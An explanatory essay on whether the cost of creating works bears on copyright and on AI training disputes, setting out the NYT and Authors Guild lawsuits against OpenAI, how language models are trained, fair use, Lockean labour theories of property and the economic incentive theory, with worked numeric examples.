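# Does the Cost of Making a Work Matter to Copyright and to AI Training?

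## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

Copyright is the legal right to control the copying of a creative work, such as a novel, song, photograph, film or computer program. In the United States, the owner also controls adaptations, distribution, and public performance and display. The right lasts for a limited time, which in many countries is the creator's life plus some decades.

Generative AI has led to a new kind of copyright dispute. Developers, the companies and people that train the AI models behind chatbots and image generators, train them on very large collections of works, often without permission. Dozens of lawsuits over such training were pending in the United States by May 2025, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

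Part of the dispute is about cost. Creators (the people who write, draw or compose works, and the companies that pay for them) say works are expensive to make and AI developers take the benefit for free. Developers and their defenders reply that a work does nothing by itself, and that developers spend heavily to turn it into something new. "Cost" has several meanings in these exchanges, and the arguments depend heavily on which one a speaker intends.

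### What copyright covers

Copyright protects expression, the particular words, notes or images that a creator chose. It does not protect ideas or facts. If someone writes a novel about a lighthouse keeper who forges letters from drowned sailors, copyright covers the sentences and, to some extent, the developed characters and detailed plot. Another novelist may write a different book from the same premise.

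Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, explain this freedom partly by cost. New works borrow from old ones, as when novelists reuse stock situations or composers reuse chord progressions. If copyright protected more of each work, new works would be more expensive to make, because their authors would have to search for older claims, pay for licences or disguise the borrowing. Most authors borrow from others and have their own work borrowed from, so they have reasons to want some limit on protection.

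Copyright protects expression but not facts, regardless of what either cost to produce. The New York Times, in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Microsoft, describes investigations that take months or years, security for reporters abroad, and lawsuits to make government information public. Much of that spending goes toward finding facts. Once the Times has published them, copyright lets a rival report the same facts in its own words.

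OpenAI and the writers suing it disagree about whether training takes expression or only what lies beneath it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the company trains models to derive broad statistical patterns of language, which copyright does not protect. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) answers that the models encode the writers' word choice, syntax, turns of phrase and characters.

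### Why copying is cheap when creation is not

A work is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. Thomas Jefferson gave the classic illustration in a letter of August 1813, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, where he compared sharing an idea to lighting one taper from another, which leaves the first flame as bright as before. Similarly, ten million people can read the same chapter of a novel without using it up. But the author may still lose a sale when someone reads a free copy, so non-rivalry alone does not settle whether copying hurts anyone.

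Landes and Posner divide the cost of a book into two parts. What they call the cost of expression consists of the author's time and effort and the publisher's spending on finding, editing and typesetting the manuscript. It stays the same whether the book sells ten copies or a million. Printing, binding and distribution, on the other hand, cost more with every copy. Suppose an author expects to sell *n* copies at price *p*, and each copy costs *c* to produce. The author covers the creation cost *E* only if

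*n*(*p* − *c*) ≥ *E*.

A copier has little or no *E* to cover and can profit at any price above *c*. For a digital file, *c* is close to zero.

Economists often go further and treat works as pure public goods, which means that nobody can shut out people who don't pay and that an extra copy costs essentially nothing. Yoo (2007) disputes that treatment in *Copyright and Public Good Economics*. The assumption is certainly too strong for some works, since the paywall the Times put up in 2011 keeps some non-payers out.

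### Kinds of cost, and value

A writer might spend three years on a novel, pay an editor and a cover designer $4,000, and sell no copies. A songwriter might write a song in an hour, record it for $500, and have a worldwide hit.

| Kind of cost | Meaning | The unsold novel | The hit song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Time and work that go into the making | Three years | One hour, plus the recording session |
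| Money spent | Payments to other people | $4,000 | $500 |
| Fixed cost | The part that is the same however many copies exist; for a work, its creation cost | Three years and $4,000 | The songwriter's time and $500 |
| Marginal cost | The cost of one more copy | Almost nothing for an e-book | Almost nothing for a download |
| Sunk cost | A cost already paid that no later decision can undo | The whole creation cost, once the book is finished | The whole creation cost, once the recording is finished |
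| Replacement cost | The cost of producing an equivalent from scratch | Low if any novel will do, high if it must match this one | Possibly hundreds of failed songs |

Effort and money often come from different people. When a film company commissions a script, it pays a scriptwriter who may work on it for a year without spending any money.

Fixed and sunk costs differ in timing. Before the novelist begins, the three years are a fixed cost of the book that she can still avoid by taking a job instead. Once she has finished, they are sunk. A payment made then can reward her, but it cannot bring about a novel that already exists, though it may encourage the next one if writers come to expect such payments.

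Replacement cost is the hardest of these to define. The songwriter's single hour understates what it takes to get a hit, because creators spend their time before anyone knows what will sell. Landes and Posner point out that the income from a success must therefore make up for failures as well. If one song in two hundred succeeds, and each takes an hour, songwriters put in two hundred hours for every hit. Replacement cost also depends on who needs the replacement. A fan will accept no substitute, but another novel may serve about as well for a developer who needs trillions of words, although replacing all novels at once would be ruinously expensive. OpenAI took this position on individual sources when it responded to the Times' lawsuit. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) quotes the company as holding that no single source, including the Times, is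 significant for what its models learn.

None of these costs measures value, which is what a work is worth to the people who use it. The novel cost far more than the song and earned nothing. Its lack of sales does not prove it worthless either, since it might find readers in fifty years or make good training text tomorrow. People in this dispute sometimes seem to argue from cost when they are arguing from value. For instance, the Times alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft recognised the value of its articles by giving them particular emphasis in training. That argument would be just as strong if the articles had cost nothing to write.

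### How developers use works in training

For a language model, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. **Collection.** The developer gathers text, much of it from the internet, and removes duplicates. A useful model needs hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words, by OpenAI's account.
2. **Tokens.** Software converts the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and cuts it into excerpts.
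3. **Prediction.** The model contains up to trillions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. From the opening of an excerpt it computes a probability for each possible next token. OpenAI gives the example "drink red wine with", after which the model might assign 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef".
4. **Adjustment.** The software compares the prediction with the word that really comes next and nudges the weights to make that word likelier. A common measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. If the word was "beef", the error is −ln 0.20, about 1.61; raising the probability to 0.30 would cut it to about 1.20. This cycle repeats millions of times with different excerpts.
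5. **Generation.** The trained model produces new text by picking a likely next token, adding it to what is there, and predicting again.

Developers check the model's progress on text they kept out of training, because they want it to handle sentences it wasn't trained on. They then train it further to answer questions and behave acceptably. Some image models work with tokens in much the same way. Others learn to remove random noise from captioned pictures, and can then make a new picture from pure noise and a caption.

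Before training begins, developers copy works by downloading them, converting them to other formats and moving them to fast storage. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that assembling a dataset this way clearly involves the owner's right of reproduction. It is less clear whether the finished weights also contain copies. OpenAI maintains that its models do not store particular excerpts during training. The Office reasons that if a model can reproduce a training text almost word for word, without the user supplying it, the text must exist in some form in the weights.

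American developers therefore depend mainly on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. The developer has to prove it, and courts weigh at least four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

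Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI relies on two California rulings that found training transformative, while the Times disputes that training is transformative and that those cases are relevant.

### The creator's argument

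Set out as premises, the argument from the creator's cost is this:

1. Works are costly to make.
2. Copying a work avoids that cost.
3. Whoever bears the cost of making something has a claim against those who benefit from it without paying.
4. Developers who train on works benefit from them without paying.
5. Therefore creators have a claim against those developers.

The New York Times comes close to making the full argument. It publishes more than 250 articles a day on average, and at the end of 2022 it had the equivalent of about 5,800 full-time employees, about 2,600 of whom were directly involved in journalism. In its complaint, the Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of seeking to "free-ride" on this "massive investment". The writers in the Authors Guild case point to their years of research and writing, and say that OpenAI downloaded their books from LibGen, a pirate library, without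 buying even one copy of each.

The claim that developers do not pay is true of much training, but not all. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* said in 2025 that companies had been feeding protected works into their models without permission or payment. But some developers hold licences, and a developer that buys a book has paid for the copy, but not for permission to train on it.

The creator's argument depends more on the general rule that bearing a cost creates a claim against people who benefit. Taken literally, that rule covers far too much. Gans describes a person who answers questions on social media about television series, another who buys business books and sells summaries of them, and a teacher who learned economics from textbooks. All of them benefit from somebody else's expensive work, and copyright does not ordinarily require them to pay for that benefit. A defender of the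 creator's argument has to explain why training is different, perhaps because the developer makes literal copies or because the model's output competes with the works.

### The developer's argument

The reply starts from the work rather than from its maker:

1. A work is inert: it yields nothing until someone does something with it.
2. Training adds the developer's own labour and capital.
3. The result, a model, is a different product from the works that went into it.
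4. Therefore the creator's cost gives the creator no claim on the model.

OpenAI devotes a section of its brief to how it "transforms" training data to build new products, and describes many years of discoveries and obstacles before ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the Times puts Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion or more. But the writers argue that companies developing technology worth trillions can afford to pay for books.

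The idea that a work is inert resembles a more careful argument in legal scholarship. The law professor Bracha argues that a copy whose expression nobody will ever consume is, for copyright, an "irrelevant physical fact". On this view, copying strictly for training doesn't infringe copyright, so the question of fair use never arises. But Bracha's claim is about what copyright protects, and it would apply equally to a developer who had trained a model for ten dollars.

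Much of what the two sides say about cost can be true together. In Gans's economic model, a creator pays *x*²/2 to make content of quality *x*, and a developer pays

*y*² / 2(1 + *γsx*)

to make an AI product of quality *y*. Here *s* is the share of the available content that the developer uses and *γ* is how much that content helps. With no content, the developer's bill is *y*²/2. When *γsx* equals 1, the bill falls by half. So the developer bears a real cost, and the creator's work makes that cost smaller.

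The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other. The creator asks the developer for payment, while the developer denies that the creator owns any part of the model. Even if the developer is right about ownership, it might still owe something for the copying, just as a baker owes a miller for flour even though the miller has no share in the cakes. This comparison favours the creator more than it should, because baking uses up the flour but training does not use up a novel.

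### Two questions about cost

Whether cost justifies having copyright at all is a question for philosophers and economists. According to the labour theory, which draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, creators have a moral right to their works because they laboured to make them. According to the incentive theory, copyright is justified to the extent that it brings about works whose value outweighs the harm done by its restrictions.

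Whether cost matters to the legality of training depends on how existing law applies, and the reason for a rule need not be the test for breaking it. Road deaths justify speed limits, but a police officer can stop a speeding driver without showing that the driver would have killed someone. Similarly, a person could believe that copyright exists to let creators recover their costs and still think that training is fair use. Someone else could reject every argument from cost but think training is unlawful because the models' output takes readers away.

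The song written in an hour and the novel written in three years can both have copyright, because American law requires originality, meaning a little creativity of the author's own, but no minimum effort. The four fair use factors also don't mention how much time or money went into making a work or using it. These can still matter indirectly. The writers in the Authors Guild case argue that a flood of AI-generated books will weaken the incentive to create, which matters partly because books take years to write. To show that harm under the fourth factor, they need evidence about the market for their books, which a record of the years they spent writing would not provide.

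## Whether labour gives a creator a right to the work

The rule that bearing a cost gives someone a claim on those who benefit gets much of its appeal from an older idea, that people own what they make. John Locke gave the best-known argument for this idea in 1689. He wrote mainly about land, acorns and deer, but since the 1980s legal scholars and philosophers have debated whether his reasoning also covers novels and songs.

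People in this debate often conflate labour, cost and desert. Labour is what a person does, cost is what she gives up to do it, and desert is what she ought to get for it. Labour can involve almost no cost, as when someone picks blackberries on a sunny afternoon, and a person can bear a considerable cost without labouring, as when she spends a day in hospital waiting rooms.

### Locke's argument for property

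Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), begins with a world that God gave to everyone in common. But nobody can eat an apple without keeping it from everyone else, and people would have starved if they had first needed the consent of all mankind. Locke therefore has to explain how a person can come to own something without that consent.

1. Everyone owns their own person, and therefore their own labour.
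2. Someone who takes a thing out of the state in which nature left it mixes labour with it.
3. The thing now contains something that belongs to that person alone.
4. So nobody else has a right to it, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others".

Philosophers call the condition in the last step the proviso. Locke's example is a man who takes a long drink from a river. Nobody can complain, because a whole river of the same water remains. Locke also says that people may take only as much as they can use before it spoils.

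Locke asks whether acorns come to belong to the person who gathers them when he eats them, boils them, or brings them home. He decides that it must be when the person picks them up, which takes about a second. Similarly, someone hunting a hare begins to own it during the chase. How hard anyone works makes no difference in these passages.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, the effort itself does seem to matter. Locke condemns a man who meddles with land that somebody else has improved, because the man wants "the benefit of another's Pains". That sounds as if the pains themselves had earned something. Locke also reckons that labour accounts for nine-tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, and for most of them ninety-nine hundredths, which suggests that people own things because they made them valuable. He did not need to choose between these reasons for ownership, since a farmer who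 clears a field mixes labour with it, suffers, and makes it more useful all at once. With creative works, these three things can occur separately.

### From acorns to novels

Locke's example is gathering wild fruit, but a novelist's raw materials are a language, a stock of plots and conventions, facts about the world, and older books that anyone may reuse. *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (Hughes, 1988) identifies three things that must be true for Locke's argument to cover such materials: producing ideas takes labour, removing an idea from the common does not significantly devalue what remains, and owning ideas does not break the rule against waste.

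Locke's proviso looks easier to satisfy for creative works than for land. When a poet writes a sonnet, other poets have about as many sonnets left to write as before. Hughes thinks the common may even grow, since a new programming language, for instance, lets people write programs they could not have written without it.

Some materials are so basic that if one person owned them, other creators would not have enough to work with. Gordon (1993), in *A Property Right in Self-Expression*, gives the example of children from warring families who fall in love, a plot used in *Romeo and Juliet*, *West Side Story* and other works. If somebody owned this plot, an unknown number of claimants could demand payment from the next film producer who used it. An American appeals court ruled in the twentieth century that nobody could own it.

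Copyright protects expression and leaves ideas free, and Hughes suspects that labour is part of the reason. Ideas often seem to come to people complete, but turning one into a finished book or a set of engineering drawings nearly always takes work. On this account, the law protects the part that people are most confident took work. This fits novels fairly well but journalism badly, because reporters often put most of their work into the facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

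Copyright's treatment of independent creation also supports the Lockean argument. If two writers produce the same paragraph without having seen each other's work, both may publish it. Chatterjee (2022) argues in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* that copyright therefore takes nothing out of the common, because everyone remains free to write what they could have written anyway. A patent, by contrast, binds even someone who made the same invention independently.

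Locke himself probably did not think of books this way. In 1694 he wrote against renewing the Licensing Act, which controlled printing in England. Chatterjee notes that he did not connect this argument to his theory of property, and that he objected to exclusive rights in any book that had been in print for fifty years. Zemer, in *The Making of a New Copyright Lockean*, puts more weight on this document and complains that most scholars read only the chapter on property. Zemer argues that Locke, in his wider writings, supports rights for authors but also recognises the public's share in making works, since authors draw on a common pool of ideas and experience. On either reading, Locke does not seem to have believed that writing a book gives someone the lasting ownership that clearing a field does.

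### Which labour counts

Whether Locke's argument concerns cost depends on why labour creates the right. Three answers are common: any labour mixed with the materials is enough; labour deserves a reward because it is unpleasant; or labour deserves a reward because it produces something of value to others. Hughes calls the second the "avoidance" view, because it treats labour as something people would rather avoid.

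Four hypothetical cases help test whether labour gives a creator a right to the work. A poet wakes with twelve good lines in her head and writes them down in two minutes. A novelist spends three years and $4,000 on a book that no one will want to read. A composer spends a year on a string quartet, enjoys every day of it, and audiences love the result. A film company pays an outside writer for a script and does none of the writing itself.

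| Work | Any labour counts | Unpleasant effort | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two-minute poem | Full right | Almost nothing | As much as readers gain from it |
| The unwanted novel | Full right | A large reward | Nothing |
| The enjoyable quartet | Full right | Little or nothing | A large reward |
| The commissioned script | The writer's right, which the company can buy | The writer's reward | Some share for each |

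If mixing any labour with a work gives its creator a right, a poet has the same right as a novelist, however much longer the novel took. The labour must have some purpose, since, as Gordon puts it, "Aimless effort is not labor", but the poet easily meets that requirement. Saying that her novel took three years therefore adds nothing to the novelist's case beyond showing that she worked.

The film company is a slightly harder case. Locke lists "the Turfs my Servant has cut" among the things that become his own property, and he calls the labour "mine". He evidently assumes that a master acquires what the servant's work produces. A modern defender would say that the writer sold the rights to the company. Either way, the company's claim depends on having acquired the labour, and it would be the same if the company had paid half as much. The payroll of The New York Times is likewise evidence that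 the paper bought its reporters' labour, but it does not make the resulting right any larger.

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, imagines an art historian who types one sentence into an image generator and gets a striking picture within seconds. Elmahjub denies that the labour theory gives anyone a right to the picture, because the software's statistical process, not the user's decisions, determines how it looks. The poet's two minutes of work do count, because she chose the words. The difference is not speed, since the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register Jason Allen's AI-made image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* even though Allen had worked through more than 600 prompts.

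**Unpleasant effort.** The avoidance view comes closest to what creators mean when they talk about cost, but Hughes points out that it would deny protection to anything made by enjoyable labour, a result he calls strange. He addresses this by comparing creating with the alternatives. Most people would still rather be on holiday than at their desks, so even pleasant work involves some sacrifice. The composer, for example, gave up a year in which she could have earned a salary or gone walking.

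Once the view covers everything a person gives up, it can also cover the film company's money. But it would then reward inefficiency. If two novelists wrote equally good books and one took twice as long, the slower one would deserve twice as much. American law does not work like this. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused copyright to a telephone directory regardless of the work that had gone into compiling it.

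Copyright is also a poor reward for suffering. The unwanted novel's author has suffered more than any of the others, so on this view she deserves the most, but copyright only lets her stop people from copying a book that nobody wants to copy. If suffering is what earns the reward, a wage or a pension would be much better.

**Value added.** On this view, Hughes explains, creators deserve a reward for producing something other people value, however little effort it took. The labour itself earns nothing, so the novelist deserves nothing and the poet may deserve a great deal. Copyright law doesn't require works to have value to others. It protects bad poetry and box-office failures, and Hughes guesses that people copyright thousands of worthless works every month. A defender can answer that protecting all works may do more good overall than trying to select the valuable ones. That may well be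 right, but it justifies copyright by its effects rather than by what each creator has earned.

Courts have sometimes combined these views. In *Mazer v. Stein* (1954), the Supreme Court wrote of "sacrificial days" that deserve rewards "commensurate with the services rendered". The sacrifice justifies the reward, but the size of the reward depends on how useful the result is to others. Creators also combine the two views when they describe how hard a book was to write and then ask for a share of what an AI company earns from it.

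### The tomato juice in the sea

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked why mixing your labour with something should make it yours. If he pours a can of his own tomato juice into the sea, does he come to own the sea, or has he just wasted his juice? Locke's third step is incomplete without a reason why the labourer gains the thing instead of losing the labour.

Gordon replies that the proviso deals with the example, because nobody can own an ocean and leave enough, and as good, for others. Smaller claims might be fine. If an artist dyes a patch of a bay to match the sunset, and boaters and swimmers have equally good water nearby, it seems reasonable to ask them to keep out of that patch.

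This shows why Nozick does not get the sea, but it does not fully explain why the artist gets the patch. Creative works may be an easier case than either, because a novelist claims only the arrangement of words she chose and not the English language, so no unowned material is in dispute.

Gordon's main argument starts from a duty not to harm other people and does not rely on the metaphor of mixing. Suppose a woman picks some wild apples in a forest, piles them up and leaves a note saying she means to take them home. A stranger takes them, though plenty of equally good apples remain within easy reach. His only possible reason is to save himself the work of picking, so he is treating her as a means to his own comfort. Gordon says the same of a copyist who adds nothing creative, copies purely for commercial reasons, and aims only to put someone else's effort in place of his own.

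Gordon argues that a musician may write songs in order to eat, so if a bootlegger takes her sales, the loss can be as serious as if he had stolen her food. Gordon is replying to the objection that a singer still has her song after someone copies it, whereas the woman in the forest has lost her apples. People who want cheap copies may benefit from the bootlegging, but they never had a right to the musician's work at that price.

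This argument explains what is wrong with a pirate edition better than the mixing argument does, but it applies to fewer cases. Someone who copies a work without leaving its creator worse off has not obviously done the wrong that the stranger did. An AI developer is also harder to judge than a bootlegger, because it uses other people's writing to avoid commissioning trillions of words but also builds something that none of those writers made. The philosopher Trystan Goetze has nonetheless used Locke to argue that AI training wrongs artists.

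The duty not to harm also binds creators. Gordon argues that a creator's exclusive right gives way if it would leave other people less able to use the common than if the work had never existed. Her example is a preacher who bans birth control or doctors on the strength of writings he calls divinely inspired. If the doubters in his congregation cannot quote and circulate the passages that undermine his reading, his ownership of the text harms them. On Gordon's account, even forty years of work on the book would not change this, because labour can entitle people to more goods than their neighbours have but not to harm others.

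### How much of a work's value its creator made

In *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), Edwin Hettinger accepted that creators may deserve something for their work, but doubted that they deserve everything the market will pay. Writers and inventors depend on earlier ones, and he compared them to the last person needed to lift a car, who does not get full credit for lifting it.

Locke's text supports this objection. In counting the labour that goes into a loaf of bread, he includes the ploughman, the reaper, the thresher and the baker, as well as the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough. He uses the example to show how little nature contributes to the bread's value, but it also implies that the baker did not create that value alone.

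One reply is that the baker bought the flour, and that a novelist takes from the public domain only what everyone is free to take, so she claims only the difference she made. This reasoning works when one person adds something to existing materials, but not when several people are all necessary. If it takes five people to lift a car and the owner will pay $100 to have it moved, each of the five can truthfully say he made a $100 difference, because the car would stay where it is without him. Their claims then add up to $500, when the owner is paying only $100.

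If a developer removes one novel from a training set of ten million books, the model will be about as good as before, so each novelist's contribution, measured individually, is close to zero. If the developer removes all the books, it loses most of what it wanted. OpenAI uses the individual measure when it says that no single source is significant for what its models learn. Creators who talk about the value of their work to the AI industry generally mean the value of all their work together. Locke's chapter does not settle which measure is right.

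Courts have occasionally tried to divide the value of a work. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, a film used a small part of a play without permission, and experts attributed the film's success to its popular stars. The playwright's side received 20% of the profits, a share calculated without using the cost of writing the play. Judge Learned Hand, who upheld the award, admitted that "strictly and literally" the problem had no solution.

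Hettinger also argues that a reward need not be property. People who do something valuable can get fees, prizes, public money, status or gratitude. Błaszczyk, in *Lockean Intellectual Property Refuted*, mentions that some communist countries, such as Cuba in the 1960s, made works public and paid their creators from state funds. There are reasons to prefer copyright to state payment, but they concern which system works better. The creator's labour alone doesn't favour either system.

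### Whether anyone needs to own a work

Seana Shiffrin's objection concerns the start of Locke's argument. As Chatterjee reconstructs it, Shiffrin thinks that most people who apply Locke to copyright concentrate on the labourer and forget that the world belonged to everyone first. The argument then goes like this:

1. The common exists for everyone to use.
2. Locke allows private ownership because people cannot use things like apples and land without keeping others from them.
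3. Any number of people can use the same idea or expression at once.
4. So nobody needs to own ideas or expressions privately, and Locke's reason for allowing it does not apply.

Błaszczyk reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from scarcity. Works, unlike apples, are scarce only if a government makes them so by law. Błaszczyk argues that because Locke was describing rights that exist before any government, he cannot have been describing copyright.

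Chatterjee's reply depends on the rule about independent creation. Shiffrin objects that people may not take things out of the common without need. A novelist who gets a copyright has not done that, because her novel was not in the common beforehand. Chatterjee concludes that the objection succeeds against patents but fails against copyright. Like most philosophers, by this account, Chatterjee finds Locke's theory implausible for ordinary property, but thinks it may work better for copyright.

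The reply is a good one for copying but a weaker one for rights over adaptations and other later uses, where someone has read the book and wants to build on it. That person is not an independent creator, and Shiffrin could fairly ask why a published book should not now count as part of the common. One possible answer comes from Gordon's example of a hungry musician, who needs to sell copies even though her listeners don't need to own them. But this answer makes the right depend on whether a particular use hurts her.

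### Moore's version, and Gamrot's objection

The most developed modern defence comes from Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*. Moore drops the metaphor of mixing and begins with something weaker than ownership. Someone who creates a work has a presumptive claim that other people leave it alone, in the way a student who writes a good exam has a claim to a good grade. The claim becomes a property right if making and keeping the work leaves nobody else worse off. If W₀ is another person's well-being just before the work existed, and W₁ is that person's well-being once the creator has made it and refused access, the creator needs

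W₁ ≥ W₀

for everyone else.

Moore's example is a recipe for spicy noodles. Nobody else had the recipe before he invented it, so if he keeps it secret, other people lose nothing and can eat something else.

Nearly any new work passes this test, and critics think it is too easy to pass. Waldron, in *From Authors to Copiers*, describes a man who has made his peace with dying of a disease he believes has no cure. Then he learns that someone has developed a drug and is giving it to friends, but will not give it to him because of his politics. The news leaves him bitter, though he was going to die anyway. Moore answers that this kind of misery is not a harm that counts. A man whose lover leaves him may be just as miserable, and few people would say that she had wronged him. The comparison is not fully convincing, since most people probably do think there is something wrong with withholding the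 drug.

Moore also raises a case where the test seems too strict. Two programmers independently write much the same software, but the first has a distribution deal and captures the market before the second can sell a copy. The second programmer is worse off than she was, so under the test the first has no right to his own program. Moore suggests that she only had the opportunity she lost because of a system of property that also allowed her rival to win, and that benefits from the system as a whole may compensate her.

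The cost of making a work plays almost no part in this argument. In one version of the noodle story, the recipe takes weeks of effort and many failures, and in another, somebody scribbles it down "in a fit of culinary brilliance", but both cooks get the same right. Moore does mention the philosopher Kenneth Himma's remark that creators spend bits of their lives on their works. But Moore's own view is that creative effort can be unpleasant, exhilarating or anything in between, and that what matters is that people choose to make it. *Intellectual Property, Personality, and Misrepresentation* (Moore, 2026) describes the natural-rights tradition similarly, as holding that labouring, thinking and persevering are voluntary and that people who do these things are entitled to what they produce.

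Gamrot (2025), in *A Critique of Moore's Intellectual Property Theory*, attacks a different part of the argument, its account of what the creator owns. Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. *Moby-Dick* as a type is a certain sequence of words, and a paperback copy is one of its tokens. Gamrot argues that people cannot possess, use or labour on types. On this view, a writer works on paper or a computer file, not on the abstract sequence of words. If that is right, Moore's theory cannot justify a right to a type, and Gamrot adds that such a right would be meaningless.

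A defender of copyright could treat it as a duty not to make new tokens of a work by copying, which doesn't require anyone to own an abstract object. However, this duty restricts what people may do with paper, ink and computers that, on Locke's theory, they already own. The defender therefore needs a reason for the restriction, and can no longer use "I made the type" as that reason.

Himma tried to avoid the difficulty by appealing to value. According to Gamrot's summary in *Inconsistencies in Himma's Intellectual Property Theory* (2023), Himma holds that even if abstract works had always existed, nobody could enjoy them until an artist or inventor did the work of making them accessible. That seems true, since an unwritten sonnet is no use to readers. But it makes the poet look like someone who has cut a path to a waterfall. She has done people a service and might well charge for it, but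 it doesn't obviously follow that she owns the waterfall.

### What labour can earn

Full ownership of the work is the most ambitious conclusion people try to draw from labour. It requires Moore's argument or something like it, along with answers to Shiffrin and Gamrot. Even if the argument succeeds, the right is the same for a poem written in two minutes as for a novel written over three years. Creators who claim ownership on these grounds therefore don't need to show how much they spent, though their receipts might help prove that they made the work.

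A right to fair reward is easier to defend, and the cost of making a work can matter to it. Bryan Cwik has argued that, without intellectual property, artists and innovators are worse placed than manual labourers. Gamrot (2026) argues against this theory in *Labor as the Basis for Intellectual Property Rights*. Cwik's comparison is most persuasive for people who work first and look for payment afterwards, such as a novelist without a contract. It is much less persuasive for a salaried reporter, who is paid for the week's work much as a gardener is. If the complaint is that artists go unpaid, paying them would answer it, even without copyright.

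Gordon's claim that a creator has a right not to be harmed by people who free-ride on her work survives the objections best. It doesn't require her to own an abstract object, and it holds even though many people can read the same book. But the size of her claim depends on how much she loses. If piracy loses $200 in sales for a novelist who spent three years on a book and $2 million for a songwriter who spent an hour on a song, the songwriter has suffered far more harm.

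Copying may be wrong partly because it saves the copier work, but the amount saved may have little to do with how much work the creator did. The stranger in the forest is at fault partly because he spared himself the picking. He saved the work he would have had to do himself, so if the woman picked slowly and stopped for lunch, he has not taken more from her. Likewise, a developer that trains on a novel saves the cost of getting equally useful text elsewhere, which doesn't depend on the three years the novelist spent writing it.

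If the right should match the cost of creating the work, it ought to end once the creator has recovered that cost. The songwriter with the worldwide hit would be entitled to $500 and a decent rate for an hour's work, with some allowance for the songs that failed. After that, anyone could copy the song for free. Few creators who appeal to the cost of their work are asking for a right this limited.

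## Whether copyright is justified because creators must recover their costs

The incentive theory treats payment to creators as a way of getting works made, rather than as something they have earned. The case for copyright depends on which works would not exist if anyone were free to copy them. Cost matters on this theory because someone who expects to lose money on a work may decide not to make it.

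The cost-recovery argument is older than copyright. *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright* (Lunney, 2026) quotes a 1586 petition by the Stationers, the guild that controlled London's book trade, to keep its members' exclusive rights to print particular books. The guild complained that the first printer "is at charge for the Author's pains", while anyone who reprints the book gets the text for nothing and can sell it for less. It predicted that without these rights, soon nobody would print any books. Four centuries later, Landes and Posner gave much the same explanation, although they said only that a book others could freely copy would probably not appear.

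### A worked example

Suppose a book costs $40,000 to create, including the author's time and the editing, and $2 a copy to print and deliver. Under copyright, the publisher charges $12 and sells 5,000 copies. Each sale brings in $10 more than the copy cost, for a total of $50,000, which covers the cost of creating the book and leaves $10,000.

Without copyright, a rival can buy one copy and reprint it. The rival has no creation cost to recover, so it can make money at $11. Another rival can then make money at $10, and so on until the price is close to the marginal cost of $2. At that price, the original publisher recovers almost none of the $40,000. If the author and publisher expect this and have no other reason to produce the book, they won't produce it.

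Suppose two other books would have the same buyers and the same marginal cost. One takes $500 worth of effort, and its author would write it anyway for pleasure. The other needs $100,000 of research.

| Creation cost | Earned towards it with copyright | Earned towards it without copyright | What copyright changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, by an author who would write anyway | $50,000 | About $0 | Nothing: the book appears either way |
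| $40,000 | $50,000 | About $0 | The book appears only with copyright |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | About $0 | Nothing: the book never appears |

Only books like the $40,000 one justify copyright. The $100,000 book would cost the most to write, but it would not be written even with copyright. A creator who says that a work was expensive to make must therefore also show that it would not exist without copyright. That depends not only on the cost but also on how many people will buy the work and on the creator's other reasons for making it.

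### What readers lose

Copyright also keeps some people from reading. Suppose each dollar off the price would attract 500 more buyers, and 10,000 people would buy the book at $2. The publisher still earns the most by charging $12, and 5,000 people who would have paid between $2 and $12 go without. On average they value the book at $7, which is $5 more than a copy costs to make. Together they lose $25,000 of benefit that nobody else gains, which economists call a deadweight loss.

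This loss is no argument against copyright for the $40,000 book, because without copyright those readers would have had no book either. Its buyers get about $25,000 more in value than they pay, and the publisher makes $10,000, so society is $35,000 better off. For the $500 book, copyright only causes the $25,000 loss, since without it everyone could have had the book for $2. If there are two such books for every one that copyright brings about, society loses $50,000 for every $35,000 it gains.

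Lunney thinks Landes and Posner are wrong to describe the balance between incentives and access as if both concerned the same work. Lunney instead weighs the gain from works that would not exist without copyright against the loss of access to works that would exist anyway. Lunney estimates that copyright adds five or six dollars to the price of a popular novel in print and more than nine dollars to the price of a digital one.

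The historian Thomas Macaulay accepted this trade-off in an 1841 speech to the House of Commons. He thought a monopoly was the least objectionable way to pay authors, but that "the evil ought not to last a day longer than is necessary".

### Why only future costs count

A publisher has to judge a book by its expected income, since successes must pay for failures. If the $40,000 book has a one in two chance of selling 5,000 copies and otherwise sells none, its expected income is only $25,000, and a sensible publisher will turn it down even with copyright. The book would be worth the risk only if a success brought in at least $80,000. A large profit on one hit therefore does not by itself show that publishers earn too much from copyright.

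Landes and Posner point out that copiers don't face the same risk, because they can wait to see which books succeed and reprint only those. In a more uncertain market, a hit has to earn more to make up for the failures, so copying it is more tempting.

Once the author has finished the book, the $40,000 cost of making it is sunk. In 1998, the United States extended copyright from fifty to seventy years after the author's death, for existing works as well as new ones. The extension could raise the prices of existing works but could not affect whether anyone wrote them.

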